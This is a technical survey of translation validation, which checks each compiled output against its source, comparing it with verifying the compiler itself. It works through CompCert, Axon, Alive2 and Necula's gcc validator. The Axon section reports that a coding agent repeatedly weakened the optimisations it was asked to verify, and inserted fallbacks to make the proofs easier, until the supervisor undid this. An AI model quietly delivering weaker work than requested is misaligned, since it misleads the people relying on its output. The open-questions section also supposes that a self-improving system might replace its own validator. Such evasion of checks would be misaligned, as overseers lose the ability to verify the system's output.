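# Translation validation: checking each generated program instead of verifying the generator

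## What it means to check each output instead of the generator

Translation validation checks whether a compiler, or any other program that writes programs, worked correctly on a particular run. After each run, a separate program called the *validator* compares the compiler's input with its output and tries to prove that the two agree. A successful proof covers every input the generated program may later receive, and it holds even if the compiler has bugs that would make it compile other programs incorrectly. The main alternative in formal verification is to prove once, in advance, that the compiler never produces a wrong output.

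A compiler translates a *source* program, written in a language that people can read, such as C, into a *target* program made of instructions for a processor. Compilers are the best-known *generators*, a term that also covers optimisers and synthesisers. An optimiser turns a program into a faster one, often in the same language. A synthesiser produces a program from a specification, which describes what the program should do but not how. A full compilation usually ends in a *binary*, a file of machine instructions that a processor can run directly but hardly anyone can read. In *Credible Compilation with Pointers*, Rinard and Marinov (1999) attribute much of the trouble with compiler errors to this unreadability. Production compilers rarely make mistakes, but when they do, there is no warning, and programmers have spent days tracking down a single bad compilation.

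Comparing two programs requires an exact account of what each one does, called its *semantics*. The semantics usually describes a run of a program as a sequence of states, each giving the values of the variables at one moment, with rules for moving from one state to the next. A good translation need not reproduce every state. In *Using Program Checking to Ensure the Correctness of Compiler Implementations*, Glesner (2003) uses a definition that counts only the states in which the program communicates with the outside world. A translation is correct if source and target pass through the same sequence of these states for every possible input. The generator may reorder, merge or delete anything in between. Much of the literature requires only *refinement*, which means that every observable behaviour of the target must be one that the source allows. The two conditions differ when the source leaves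 something open, such as the order in which two tasks run, and the target fixes it.

*Credible Compilation* (Rinard, 1999) gives an example in which a loop adds x + y to a counter i. The compiler works out that x is always 1 and y is always 2 at this point, so it replaces i + x + y with i + 3. The proof must show that this replacement preserves the meaning of this program. A compiler that replaced x + y with 3 in every program would be broken, but it would still translate this program correctly, and a validator would be right to accept the result.

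### Proving, testing and checking

A generator G translates a source program S into a target program G(S). Verifying the generator means proving that, for every source S and every input x, G(S) behaves on x in a way that S allows. Translation validation checks this property for a single S, the program just compiled, but still for every x. Testing also fixes S, but tries only a finite list of inputs. Validation therefore gives up only the guarantee about other sources, and each new source needs its own check. It is harder than testing because a program may accept infinitely many inputs and never stop running, so the validator has to reason about the code instead of just executing it.

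*Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (Rinard, 2026) describes a compiler that an AI coding agent, Claude Code, wrote under Rinard's supervision. It lists bugs that test programs exposed with almost no effort on his part. In one, the code for taking a remainder overwrote a register (one of the processor's few fast storage slots) before a later instruction had read it. Tests like these take little effort and catch common faults early, but they give no assurance about inputs that nobody tried.

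Rinard and Marinov call a compiler with a full proof "totally correct" and concede that, all else being equal, anyone would prefer it to one whose outputs need checking. But the proof has to be about the compiler's own code, so its developers must write the compiler in a form that suits the proof. In 1999 this had confined totally correct compilers to a limited set of languages and algorithms. That is less true now, because CompCert, an optimising compiler for a large part of C, has a machine-checked proof. Even so, its developers did not prove every part of it. Like the original, *CompCert4Lean* (2026), a port of CompCert to the proof language Lean, has no proof for the algorithm that assigns values to registers. Instead, each assignment has to pass a validator that does have a proof.

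### The argument that a proof freezes the design

Translation validation grew out of a European project called SACRES (Safety Critical Embedded Systems). Siemens, British Aerospace and the engine maker SNECMA used the project's code generators to translate programs into C from Signal, a language for controllers that react continually to their surroundings. *Translation Validation: From Signal to C*, by Pnueli, Shtrichman and Siegel, explains that nobody had a convincing way to show the certification authorities that generated code was correct, so the normal practice was to write the code by hand and then test it at length. The paper also describes proving the generators correct as prohibitive. The project had two generators, one from the French company TNI and one from the research institute Inria. Each had more than 20,000 lines of code, they applied over 100 optimisation rules, and their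 developers kept changing them.

*Translation Validation* (Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman, 1998) argues for a new approach mainly because a proof about a compiler covers only one version of its code, and even a slight change means redoing the proof. Since the proof is extremely laborious, a team that has one has a strong reason to leave the compiler alone, so verification tends to freeze the design and discourage improvement. A tool that compares only the input and output of each run ignores how the generator got from one to the other, which leaves developers free to revise the generator. *Validation of Optimizing Compilers* (Zuck, Pnueli and Leviathan, 2001) adds that the compiler may be proprietary, in which case outsiders have no code to prove anything about.

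The SACRES validator supported the argument in one respect. The same tool, which needed no manual help, checked the output of both generators, because both used the same definition of correct code. Pnueli, Shtrichman and Siegel ran it on the code for a turbine-control system, a 6,000-line Signal program with more than 1,000 variables. Zuck and colleagues reported that it checked about 10,000 lines of source in about ten minutes.

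Coding agents that write proofs have probably weakened the worry that verification freezes a compiler's code, but they haven't removed it. In a second 2026 paper by Rinard, *Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development*, an agent wrote both the optimisations and their proofs. Changes to a verified optimisation still broke its proof and set off a cascade of further repairs, which discouraged tuning. Rinard nonetheless considers verification feasible for the three fairly simple optimisations he tried. This evidence suggests that the freeze depends on how much work it takes to repair the proofs, and that this work is decreasing.

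The argument also has a limit, which Pnueli and colleagues partly acknowledged when they said that a set of validation tools has to fit the particular translator. Their own tools worked because the generated C always consisted of one main loop with its stages in a known order. The generator's developers could have changed this structure freely, but the validator would then have needed a good deal of work. Some of the freezing therefore moves from the generator's code to the patterns that the validator can recognise. This does less harm, because a validator that falls behind its generator should start rejecting correct programs, which is a nuisance but not a danger.

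### The analyser and the proof checker

The validator that Pnueli and colleagues proposed consists of two programs. The larger one, the analyser, receives the source and the target and represents both in a single mathematical model, which is necessary when the languages differ as much as Signal and C. It then looks for a proof that the target refines the source. If it finds one, it writes out the full proof as a proof script. If it finds that the target is wrong, it returns a counterexample, a scenario in which the generated code does something that the source would not, which gives the developers evidence that their compiler needs repair.

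A smaller program, which the paper calls a "rudimentary proof checker", then goes through the proof script and gives the final approval. The two programs are separate because the analyser has to search, and programs that search are complicated and liable to have bugs. The checker only has to confirm that each step of a finished argument follows from what came before. Its designers wanted it simple enough to be almost "verifiable by inspection". If a bug in the analyser produces a bad script, a sound checker will reject it.

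This works because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Glesner makes this point about the later stages of a compiler, where the generator must search an enormous number of possible instruction arrangements for an efficient one. The checker only has to establish that the chosen arrangement is correct, not that it is the best. Separating generation from checking does not protect against a mistake in the shared model. If the model misdescribes C, the checker will accept a valid proof about a program that behaves differently from the real one.

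Translation validation is easy to confuse with two related ideas, proof-carrying code and credible compilation. In proof-carrying code, the proof shows that one program obeys a safety policy, and there is no source program to compare it with. Necula and Lee (1996) applied this approach to binaries from untrusted suppliers in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*. Credible compilation, which Rinard and Marinov describe, is a form of translation validation in which the generator supplies evidence for each output, called a *certificate*, so the checker does not need a separate analyser.

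### Three verdicts and two errors

In the original design, the analyser returns either a proof or a counterexample. But as Pnueli and colleagues say, no algorithm can find the required proof for an arbitrary pair of programs, so a validator may run out of time or methods before finding either. Working validators therefore need three verdicts: *accept*, *reject* and *undecided*.

A system that only checks certificates tends not to distinguish incorrect translations from undecided ones. A failed certificate shows only that this particular argument does not work, and the translation may still be correct. In his 1999 report, Rinard writes that "all bets are off" in this situation. Most users will decline to run either kind of program. The difference matters more to developers, because a counterexample points to a bug in the generator, while an undecided case may only mean that the validator is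 weak. Zuck and colleagues found a real bug in a research compiler for a new class of processor while trying out their validation method.

A validator can make two kinds of error. A *false acceptance* is an incorrect translation that the validator accepts. A *false alarm* is a correct translation that it does not accept, either because it wrongly rejects the translation or because it cannot decide. Rinard's comparison contains several false alarms. The checker needed more algebraic simplification before it could accept some correct certificates, and further changes to handle unusual cases such as an instruction that loops back to itself.

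Another bug in the Axon compiler shows how a false acceptance could happen. The compiler's register allocator placed values in register x18, which macOS reserves for its own use. A test program caught the bug, but Rinard observes that a correctness proof could easily have missed it, because the formal model of the machine described the processor and had no obvious place for operating system rules.

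A false acceptance is much more harmful than a false alarm. After a false alarm, there is usually another program to use. When an optimisation fails its check, for example, Axon discards it and keeps the previous, slower program, which a separate proof guarantees to be correct. After a false acceptance, the user has a wrong program with a certificate of its correctness, and may look for the fault elsewhere first. It therefore makes sense to design validators to reject a program when a check is inconclusive, but only up to a point, because a validator that rejected everything would be useless even though it would never make a false acceptance.

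Translation validation has spread beyond safety-critical controllers. According to *ForTress* (2026), a paper on translating Fortran into Python with language models, production compilers now use it on a substantial scale.

### Two open questions

So far we have assumed that source and target use the same arithmetic, but often they don't. A source language may specify whole numbers of any size, so that x + 1 is always greater than x, whereas adding 1 to the largest value in a 32-bit register typically gives the smallest. Real numbers are a bigger problem because processors mostly approximate them. Limited memory raises a similar difficulty. As Glesner notes, nearly all possible inputs are too long to fit into any existing computer, and if running out of resources is always an acceptable reason to fail, then a compiler that reports this failure for every program is formally correct. Under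 a strict reading of refinement, almost every useful translation from such a source is incorrect, while a loose reading may accept any translation. What should a validator require of the target when its arithmetic differs from the source's?

The other question concerns generators that change themselves. Suppose a self-improving system builds its next version, its *successor*, and emits it as a binary. The generator is then the system itself, along with any compilers it uses, and it is meant to change with each version. The freezing argument applies especially strongly here, because a proof about the current version does not cover the next one. Checking each binary seems the natural alternative, since the check does not depend on how the binary was produced. But someone has to supply a source to check it against, and a successor may eventually try to replace the validator too. Could such a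 system validate every successor it emits, and what would a long chain of accepted binaries then guarantee?

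## Deciding whether to check outputs or verify the generator

If a validator has been proved correct, any output it accepts is as trustworthy as one from a verified generator. The choice between the two methods therefore depends mostly on how much work each requires. Verifying the generator takes the most work at the start and at each revision, while checking outputs adds work to every run.

### The terms of the comparison

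Suppose that every cost is in the same unit, such as hours. Checking is the cheaper method when

B + N(c + qL) < P + mR

On the right, P is the cost of the first proof, m is the number of later revisions that break it, and R is the average cost of a repair. On the left, B is the cost of building the validator, including its own proof and any later extensions. N is the number of runs, and c is the extra time per run compared with the verified generator. q is the fraction of runs that end in a refusal, and L is the loss from each refusal. Both methods require writing a generator, so that cost drops out, at least if the two versions are about equally hard to write.

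P depends on how complicated the generator's algorithm is, and for some generators a proof is infeasible. Nobody has a correctness proof for gcc, the GNU compiler, so a team that must use it can only test or check its output. The design-freezing argument concerns the product mR, which is largest for a young compiler whose developers are still tuning it. B is small when an answer is much easier to check than to find, and several generators can share it if one validator handles all their outputs. N may be smaller than it looks, because only the version that users will run needs a check, but a team that checks only its final builds will find out about refusals late.

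The refusal rate q depends heavily on how much the generator changes the program. Hasp Project's *Progress in Formal Verification of Compilers* (2024), a set of course slides, describes a validator that checked gcc's machine code for seL4, an operating system kernel of about 9,500 lines of C. At a low optimisation level (-O1), the validator accepted almost 100 per cent in an hour. At the next level (-O2), it accepted about 55 per cent in four and a half hours.

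The rate also depends on the information the generator is given. *DeCompCert* (Priya, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a decompiler, which reconstructs C code from the low-level code that a compiler produced. Given the exact types of each function's arguments and results, the decompiler found an acceptable reconstruction in all 3,173 test cases. When it had to infer those types, it succeeded in 1,874 of 3,164 cases, or 59 per cent. Longer searches and suggestions from other tools raised this to 82 per cent. The validators were the same throughout, so missing information caused the failures, not a stricter check.

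### The Axon compiler

The best available measurements of these terms come from Axon, a compiler that Rinard built with a coding agent. Axon translates a language resembling an early Fortran into code for ARM processors. The language has 64-bit integers, floating-point numbers, booleans, one-dimensional arrays, conditionals and loops, but no procedures. The agent wrote the whole compiler and its proofs in Lean in 34 days. Of roughly 38,000 lines, about 31,000 are theorems and their proofs.

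Axon first breaks the source program into a list of small instructions called three-address code. It can then run up to nine kinds of optimisation on this list before turning it into ARM instructions. The first and last stages have full correctness proofs, while each optimisation produces a certificate that is examined by a checker with its own proof.

Rinard divided the work this way because the stages differ in how often they change. The agent wrote the two translation stages essentially once, and their proofs go through the language's constructs case by case, which coding agents do well. Optimisations change constantly while a compiler is being tuned, and proving them correct often requires a good deal of theory about how values flow through a program. Another reason not to rely on checking for the translation stages was Axon's theorem that every well-formed source program compiles. Rinard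 thinks this theorem would have been practically impossible to prove if a checker could reject either stage's output.

The checker has about 1,000 lines of code and over 4,500 lines of proof, which is a lot for nine optimisations that total about 1,350 lines. But with the checker in place, changing the optimisations took very little work. The agent once suggested a new rule for choosing which values to move to memory when the registers run out. It wrote the code within minutes, and performance improved by up to a factor of 1.85. No proof had to change, so Rinard could use the rule immediately without reading the code.

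The checker also made it safe to use an optimisation that was wrong in general. An early version of the pass that moves constant assignments out of loops assumed that a variable set to a constant inside a loop has that value throughout the loop. The checker rejected the optimisation when a loop set the variable to two different constants, which makes the assumption false. The assumption holds for ordinary loops, so their certificates passed and the programs ran faster. L is small in Axon because rejecting an optimisation loses only the speed it would have added.

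Checking each output adds to compile time. With all optimisations on, Axon took about 103 seconds to compile the slowest of its 24 benchmark programs, compared with about one second with them off. Rinard attributes roughly 90 per cent or more of the added time to checking certificates for the lighter optimisations, but under 2 per cent for register allocation, the most complex optimisation.

### Building the same optimisations both ways

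Rinard then used Axon for what he describes as the first quantitative comparison of the two methods. He started from a version of the compiler with no real optimisations and had the agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7, add three, each in a checked and a verified form. Unreachable code elimination deletes instructions that no run can reach. Dead assignment elimination deletes assignments whose values the program never reads. Constant propagation replaces variables with their values where the compiler can work these out in advance. The agent built the second optimisation as an extension of the first, which let Rinard measure how much work it took to modify existing code. It always built the checked version before the verified one.

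The table gives the agent's active time, which is the time it spent thinking or interacting with Rinard, and the number of tokens (fragments of text) it generated.

| Work | Active time (h:min) | New tokens (millions) | Proof lines added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachable code, checked | 0:18 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Unreachable code, verified | 5:58 | 12.27 | 4,348 |
| Dead assignments added, checked | 1:05 | 1.86 | 0 |
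| Dead assignments added, verified | 8:11 | 16.35 | 8,158 |
| Constant propagation, checked | 1:10 | 1.75 | 0 |
| Constant propagation, verified | 9:40 | 17.86 | 6,131 |
| Checker update for unreachable code | 1:21 | 2.58 | 151 |
| Checker update for constant propagation | 0:16 | 0.36 | 81 |
| Checker update for all three | 2:18 | 4.10 | 559 |

Verifying unreachable code elimination took nearly six hours, while the checked version took 18 minutes and a single prompt. For the three optimisations, in the order of the table, verifying took 19.9, 7.6 and 8.3 times as much active time as checking, and 25.0, 8.8 and 10.2 times as many tokens. Almost all of the difference was work on proofs.

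These ratios leave out the last three rows, which cover updates to the checker. The checked optimisations needed no proofs of their own, but reducing the checker's false alarms and speeding it up meant repairing its proof. The updates took 3 hours 55 minutes in total, longer than the 2 hours 33 minutes the agent spent on the three checked optimisations. When Rinard includes the updates, the ratios fall to between 3.5 and 4.3. He regards the updates as general infrastructure because later optimisations will benefit from them too. That seems fair for a compiler that will have many optimisations, but a team that wants only two or three should use the lower figures.

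Even the lower figures exclude the original checker, which existed before the experiment began. Its proof is over 4,500 lines long, about the same as the proof of the first verified optimisation. Lines of proof are a crude measure of effort, but this suggests that a team starting from nothing might recover the effort of building a checker after one or two simple optimisations, and save more work with each one it added after that.

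The agent repeatedly weakened an optimisation to make the proof easier. Its first verified version of unreachable code elimination replaced the unreachable instructions with halt instructions instead of removing them. Its early version of dead assignment elimination handled only three of nine kinds of assignment, and it counted an assignment as dead only if the program never read that variable anywhere. In both cases the agent also inserted tests that skipped the optimisation at run time if they failed, so it fell back on a form of checking where the proof was hard. Rinard had it remove these restrictions, which took many of the extra sessions. Anyone estimating P should therefore check whether the proof covers the optimisation they wanted or a weaker one.

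The experiment had one supervisor and one agent, working on one compiler and three fairly simple optimisations. Rinard warns that other supervisors or agents could get different results. The verified versions came second, when Rinard already knew what each optimisation had to do, so verification may have seemed to take slightly less effort than it does. He expects the gap to be wider for complex optimisations such as register allocation. A wider gap needn't make verification impractical, since he has since completed a verified version of lazy code motion, another reputedly difficult optimisation.

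### What checking costs at run time

Rinard also timed both versions on the Livermore kernels, 24 short scientific programs. The next table gives his results in milliseconds for a small kernel, k03_dot, and the largest, k18_hydro_2d. The final column is the total time for the three steps of the checked version.

| Kernel and optimisation | Verified | Checked: optimise | Checked: write certificate | Checked: check | Checked: total |
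|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k03_dot, constant propagation | 1.19 | 0.033 | 0.040 | 3.36 | 3.43 |
| k18_hydro_2d, constant propagation | 4,127.36 | 24.93 | 3.79 | 401.17 | 429.89 |
| k03_dot, unreachable code and dead assignments | 0.394 | 0.160 | 0.831 | 3.40 | 4.39 |
| k18_hydro_2d, unreachable code and dead assignments | 606.52 | 4.18 | 135.70 | 395.86 | 535.74 |

Checking takes most of the time in every checked run. For constant propagation on the small kernel, the optimisation takes 0.033 milliseconds and the check takes about a hundred times as long, so the checked version is almost three times slower than the verified one. On the large kernel, however, the verified version takes more than nine times as long as the checked one.

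How often this reversal happens depends on the optimisation. With the steps added up, the checked version of constant propagation was faster on 11 of the 24 kernels, mostly the larger ones. The checked version of the combined removal of unreachable code and dead assignments was faster only on k18_hydro_2d.

The verified versions are slower on large programs because of their algorithms, which the agent chose partly because they were easy to prove correct. It used lists where hash maps would have been faster, and it wrote analyses that went through the whole program repeatedly until nothing changed. A faster method keeps a worklist of the instructions that may still need processing. When Rinard had the agent switch the dead assignment analysis to a worklist, the analysis ran 35 to 393 times faster. The proof still needed one complete pass over the program at the end, although the worklist had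 already found the answer. Rinard thinks more proof work could bring the verified versions close to the speed of the unverified code. They would then be faster than the checked versions on every kernel, because they do no checking, but P would be higher.

These figures can go into the inequality. Verifying constant propagation took 9 hours 40 minutes. Building the checked version took 5 hours 56 minutes less, or 21,360 seconds, even counting the two later checker updates in full, which favours verification. On k03_dot, checking adds 2.24 milliseconds to each run. If a second of the agent's time counts the same as a second of compile time, and there are no refusals or revisions, verification breaks even after about 9.5 million compilations. On k18_hydro_2d it never does, because the verified version runs more slowly and took longer to build. But if the verified version ran as fast as the unverified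 optimiser, at about 25 milliseconds, checking would add 405 milliseconds to each run, and the break-even point would fall to about 53,000 compilations. A popular compiler could reach that quickly, so a slow checker can be a reason to choose verification even when the checker took much less time to build.

### Why verified compilers use both methods

The most developed verified compilers combine proofs and checks. CompCert's documentation (2025) lists 20 passes between C and assembly code. Every pass has a proof of the transformation itself except register allocation, which relies on a validator.

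The code that enters this pass can use any number of variables, but the processor has only a few registers. The allocator has to place the variables so that two values needed at the same time never occupy the same register, and it moves whatever doesn't fit to memory. The blog post *register allocation*, by an intern at the French research group Gallium, notes that the problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that always finds a solution quickly, and practical allocators rely on complicated rules of thumb. Checking that a finished allocation has no conflicts is much easier.

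In earlier versions of CompCert, an unproved program searched for a register allocation, a proved checker confirmed that it had no conflicts, and the rest of the pass had a conventional proof. Blazy, Robillard and Appel later proved a search program correct. *Validating Register Allocation and Spilling* (Rideau and Leroy, 2010) reports that fully verifying the original passes took more than 10,000 lines of proof in total. Rideau and Leroy instead wrote a validator for the whole job, including the moves to and from memory, and proved it correct in 900 lines.

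The other terms in the inequality were also favourable. The validator added 6 per cent to total compile time, raised no false alarms on CompCert's test programs, and found several mistakes in the new allocator that Rideau and Leroy were developing. Current versions of CompCert use their validation algorithm. The *Allocation* module passes each function to an allocator written in OCaml, an ordinary programming language, and then runs the proved check on the result.

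The intern's project shows why it helps to be able to change an allocator without a new proof. He replaced CompCert's allocator with an experimental one that treated part of the job as a mathematical optimisation problem. The new allocator made one artificial example much faster, but the results on ordinary benchmarks were unimpressive, and compiling them took about five minutes instead of two seconds. He had to update the validator because CompCert's internal languages had changed, but he didn't have to prove anything about the new allocator, which turned out not to be worth keeping.

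L is higher in CompCert than in Axon because CompCert cannot produce machine code without an allocation. If the validator rejects one, compilation stops with an error. Rideau and Leroy concede that their method cannot rule out unnecessary errors of this kind, whereas a fully verified allocator could be proved never to fail.

One reason not to check every pass is that rejections add up. If the checks on 20 passes each independently rejected 1 per cent of programs, about 18 per cent would fail to compile. Checking also adds little when a pass simply replaces each construct with a fixed equivalent, because the proof is fairly short and a checker might repeat most of the work. Priya and colleagues follow a similar rule in their decompiler. They prove the steps where each low-level construct has one high-level counterpart, and use validators where the decompiler has to search among several possible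 reconstructions.

CompCert's parser works out the grammatical structure of the C source. AbsInt's *The structure of CompCert* explains that a tool called Menhir generates the parser from the grammar of C, along with a proof that this particular parser is correct. Menhir therefore works like a generator that supplies a certificate. It needs to run only when the grammar changes, so N is tiny and it hardly matters how long the check takes.

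The best method can also change during a project. Rinard recommends checking an optimisation while its developers are still tuning it, and verifying it once they know what they want, when m should be small. CompCert's register allocator moved from verification to checking. Its verified strategy for moving values to memory was very simple, but worked well enough on processors with plenty of registers. To generate good code for x86 processors, which had few, the developers needed more sophisticated strategies. Rideau and Leroy called proving those "a daunting task", and the validator let them try several without proving any.

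## Proving that one output matches its source

To check an output, a validator needs a definition of agreement between the source and the output, a list of places where they should agree, and a proof that they agree there however long they run. The validator's developers choose the definition once. The list and the proof differ for each program, so the validator has to find them or get them from the generator.

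### Deciding what has to agree

The definition of agreement covers only certain events or values, called *observables*. *Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler* (Necula, 2000) describes a validator for gcc whose observables are function calls and returns. Two calls match if they go to the same function with the same arguments and memory contents. Two returns match if they have the same return value and memory contents. A stricter definition, such as one requiring identical memory operations, would rule out useful optimisations, while one requiring only that the target be as memory-safe as the source would miss subtle compiler bugs.

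The relation to prove between source and target is usually refinement rather than strict equality, so that the target can settle a choice that the source leaves open. *Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) presents a validator that checks refinement for LLVM, a compiler framework used for languages such as C, Rust and Swift. Without undefined behaviour, refinement reduces to ordinary equivalence.

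Undefined behaviour is the most permissive case. The C standard places no requirement on a program that adds 1 to the largest signed integer, so any result is acceptable. On common processors, the result wraps around to the smallest integer. The blog post *Alive2 Part 1* notes that replacing the undefined result with the wrapped one is a legal refinement, but the reverse would be wrong because it would make a defined result undefined.

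*Alive2 Part 2* gives an example in which an LLVM optimisation broke this rule. The source tests x, and tests y only if x is true. The optimised version tests x & y instead. Suppose that x is false and y is *poison*, LLVM's marker for the result of certain meaningless operations. The source never tests y, so its behaviour is well defined. The optimised version branches on a value that depends on y, which is undefined behaviour. One repair is to apply LLVM's *freeze* instruction to y first, replacing poison with an arbitrary but fixed value. Since x is false, x & y is then false whatever that value is.

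The definition must also cover programs that never stop. If a validator compared only final results, a target that ran forever would pass because it would never produce a wrong result. Necula therefore requires the source and target to have the same termination behaviour. Zaks and Pnueli, in *CoVaC*, also cover programs that are meant to run indefinitely. They let the two programs take different numbers of steps between observable events, but the difference must be finite, so neither program can run forever without reaching an event that the other reaches.

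### The MUX example in full

The first paper on translation validation works through a small Signal program called MUX. It reads a number, counts down from it to 1, and then reads another. Signal's variables are called *signals*, and a signal can be absent at a given instant. MUX has an input FB, an output N and a local signal ZN, with three rules that apply at the same time:

- N equals FB when FB is present, and ZN − 1 otherwise.
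- ZN is the previous value of N, starting at 1.
- FB is present exactly when ZN ≤ 1.

If the inputs are 3 and then 5, the first five instants are as follows.

| Signal | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB | 3 | absent | absent | 5 | absent |
| N | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| ZN | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The compiler turns these rules into a C function that the main program calls in an endless loop. C variables are never absent, so the compiler adds two true-or-false variables, h1 and h2, to record which signals are present.

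| Label | C code, slightly condensed | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| l0 | h1 = TRUE | N and ZN are always present |
| l1 | h2 = ZN <= 1 | decide whether FB is present |
| l2 | if (h2) read(FB) | take an input if one is due |
| l3 | if (h2) N = FB, else N = ZN - 1 | compute the output |
| l4 | write(N) | send the output |
| l5 | ZN = N | save N for the next iteration |

Pnueli and colleagues compare the programs each time the C code is about to run line l5. At this *observation point*, the code has computed the new N but has not yet overwritten ZN, so the two variables belong to the same instant of the Signal program. Comparing FB takes more care because in the second iteration its C variable still contains 3, although the signal is absent.

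The *mapping* from C variables to signals takes this into account. At l5, the signals N and ZN have the values of the C variables of the same name, and FB has its C value if h2 is true. In all other cases, the signals are absent. Both models also contain an extra variable, m, that stores the latest value of N. The Signal model requires m to define the previous value of N, and the C model updates its copy between l4 and l5.

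The proof must cover every state that the C program can reach, but the set of reachable states is hard to compute. Pnueli and colleagues use an *invariant* instead, a condition that is true at the start and that every step preserves. All reachable states satisfy it, and perhaps some unreachable ones too. The main parts of MUX's invariant are:

- After l1 has run, h2 is true exactly when ZN ≤ 1.
- At l4 and l5, N = FB if h2 is true, and N = ZN − 1 if it is false.
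- Everywhere except l5, ZN = m, or 1 if m is still empty.
- At l5, m = N.

Their refinement rule then has five premises:

1. The invariant holds in the C program's initial state.
2. Every step of the C program preserves the invariant.
3. The mapping takes the initial C state to an initial state of the source.
4. From any state that satisfies the invariant, every C step maps to a step that the source allows.
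5. The mapping either keeps the value of an observable or marks it as absent.

Most of the proof effort goes into the fourth premise, particularly for the step from l4 to l5, when the new values become visible. If h2 is true, the invariant gives ZN ≤ 1 and N = FB, and the mapping marks FB as present, as the source requires when ZN ≤ 1. If h2 is false, then ZN > 1, FB is absent and N = ZN − 1, as the source requires. In both cases ZN equals the old value of m, or 1 in the first iteration, so ZN is the previous value of N. Every other C step maps to an idle step, in which all signals are absent and m does not change. The Signal model allows idle steps at any time.

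Suppose a faulty compiler had written ZN < 1 at l1. Since ZN starts at 1, the C program would skip the first read and output 0, although the source must read an input whenever ZN ≤ 1. The fourth premise would fail, and the first iteration would be a counterexample.

The five premises have a gap, because the source can idle forever. A mapping that always marked every signal as absent and kept m empty would satisfy them for any C program. The proof is therefore meaningful only because the validator derives a suitable mapping from the code, rather than accepting any mapping that satisfies the premises. In their follow-up paper, Pnueli and colleagues close the gap by treating an input as present if the current iteration has read it, and an output as present if the iteration has written it. They also combine the loop body into one step, so that one C iteration matches one instant of the Signal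 program. The mapping is then the only invariant they need.

The validator can find the mapping and the invariant automatically because the generated loop has a fixed structure. It collects the conditions on the paths that lead to each assignment. N receives a value whether h2 is true or false, so it is always present, while FB receives one only when h2 is true. The proof treats all these variables as integers of unlimited size, although C integers have a limited range.

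Stream languages still pose the same problem. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) covers Copilot, which is a language for writing monitors and also compiles to C. In its thermostat example, the C program keeps five average temperatures in a buffer, so the match at step n links the buffer to elements n to n + 4 of the source stream instead of linking single values.

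### Loops that the compiler has rearranged

One observation point was enough for MUX because each iteration in C corresponds to one instant in Signal. An optimising compiler can rearrange a program's loops, so the validator needs a *simulation relation*, a list of matching points in the two programs with conditions linking their variables at each point. The relation is correct if the rest of the two runs are equivalent whenever the programs start from a matching pair of points whose conditions hold.

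Necula illustrates this with a loop that stores g × i + 3 in element i of an array a, for i from 0 to n − 1. In the target, registers r0 and r2 hold i and the next value to store. Two memory slots, here called s1 and s2, hold n and g.

| Source | Target |
|---|---|
| b0: set i to 0 | b4: set r0 to 0; if s1 > 0 go to b6, otherwise to b5 |
| b1: if i < n go to b3, otherwise to b2 | b6: set s2 to g and r2 to 3 |
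| b3: store g × i + 3 in a[i]; add 1 to i; go to b1 | b7: store r2 in a[r0]; add 1 to r0; add s2 to r2; if r0 < s1 repeat b7, otherwise go to b5 |
| b2: return i | b5: return r0 |

The compiler has moved the loop test to the end of the loop and loads g only once. It has also replaced the multiplication with a running total, an optimisation called *strength reduction*. Each of the five rows in the simulation relation also requires the two memories to match. The fourth row includes i = 0 because r2 starts at 3, which is correct only for the first element.

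| Row | Source | Target | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b0 | b4 | n = s1 |
| 2 | b1 | b4 | i = 0, n = s1 |
| 3 | b2 | b5 | i = r0 |
| 4 | b3 | b6 | i = 0, i = r0, n = s1 |
| 5 | b3 | b7 | i = r0, n = s1, g = s2, g × i + 3 = r2 |

To check a row, the validator assumes its conditions and runs both programs forward until they reach another row or return. From row 1, the source sets i to 0 and moves to b1 while the target stays at b4, so the programs arrive at row 2. Row 2's first condition, i = 0, now holds, and n = s1 still holds because neither value has changed.

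From row 5, both programs may leave the loop or go round again. For another iteration, the validator has to show that they make the same decision, which means that i + 1 < n exactly when r0 + 1 < s1. This follows from i = r0 and n = s1. Both programs also store the same value in the same place, because r2 = g × i + 3. The hardest condition to re-establish is the last one. After the iteration, i has increased by 1 and r2 by s2, so the validator must prove

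g × (i + 1) + 3 = r2 + s2

The left side expands to g × i + g + 3. Since g × i + 3 = r2 and g = s2, the two sides are equal.

This argument assumes that storing a value in a[i] never changes g. But C does not check that i is within the array, and a write beyond the end might overwrite g. Such a write is undefined behaviour, so gcc ignores the possibility. Necula's validator ignores it too, since otherwise it would reject a legitimate optimisation.

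If all five checks succeed, induction extends the result to any number of iterations. Alive2 unrolls each loop only up to a fixed number of iterations, so it can miss a bug that appears only in later iterations.

### Necula's results on gcc

The compiler makes the changes, so it could supply the simulation relation itself. Necula wanted to leave gcc unmodified, so he inferred the relation from the intermediate code that gcc can print after each pass. His tool goes through the two versions together and infers whether gcc kept, reversed or removed each branch in the source. It uses clues such as the order of function calls and the serial numbers that gcc attaches to instructions. A wrong guess usually leads to conditions that the tool can't prove, which causes a false alarm. It shouldn't cause a false acceptance, because the tool still has to prove every condition.

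CoVaC combines source and target into a single program that runs both in step, then looks for invariants of that program. Zaks and Pnueli could therefore reuse existing methods for analysing a single program. In one example, the tool first finds that both loop counters equal the same fixed starting value. Once it adds the loop body, the counters can take other values, so it keeps only the weaker condition that they are equal, which is enough to match up the loop exits. The construction covers only targets in which each loop corresponds to a loop in the source.

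Necula tested his validator by compiling gcc 2.91, which has 5,909 functions, and the Linux 2.2 kernel, which has 2,627. The table shows the results for gcc on a 400 MHz machine.

| Optimisation | Branches not matched | Conditions not proved | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch optimisation | 1.2% | 1.3% | 8.4 |
| Removing repeated calculations | 1.5% | 3.5% | 7.3 |
| Loop optimisation | 3.0% | 3.2% | 17.3 |
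| Register allocation | 0% | 0.1% | 9.9 |
| Instruction scheduling | 0% | 0.01% | 8.8 |

Validation made compilation about four times slower, or about eight times slower counting the time to print and read the intermediate code. False alarms were very rare for most optimisations, but for some they affected about 10 per cent of functions. In a program the size of gcc, someone would have to inspect around 590 functions after a single pass. Necula conceded that he would have to reduce the number of false alarms before the tool could be practical.

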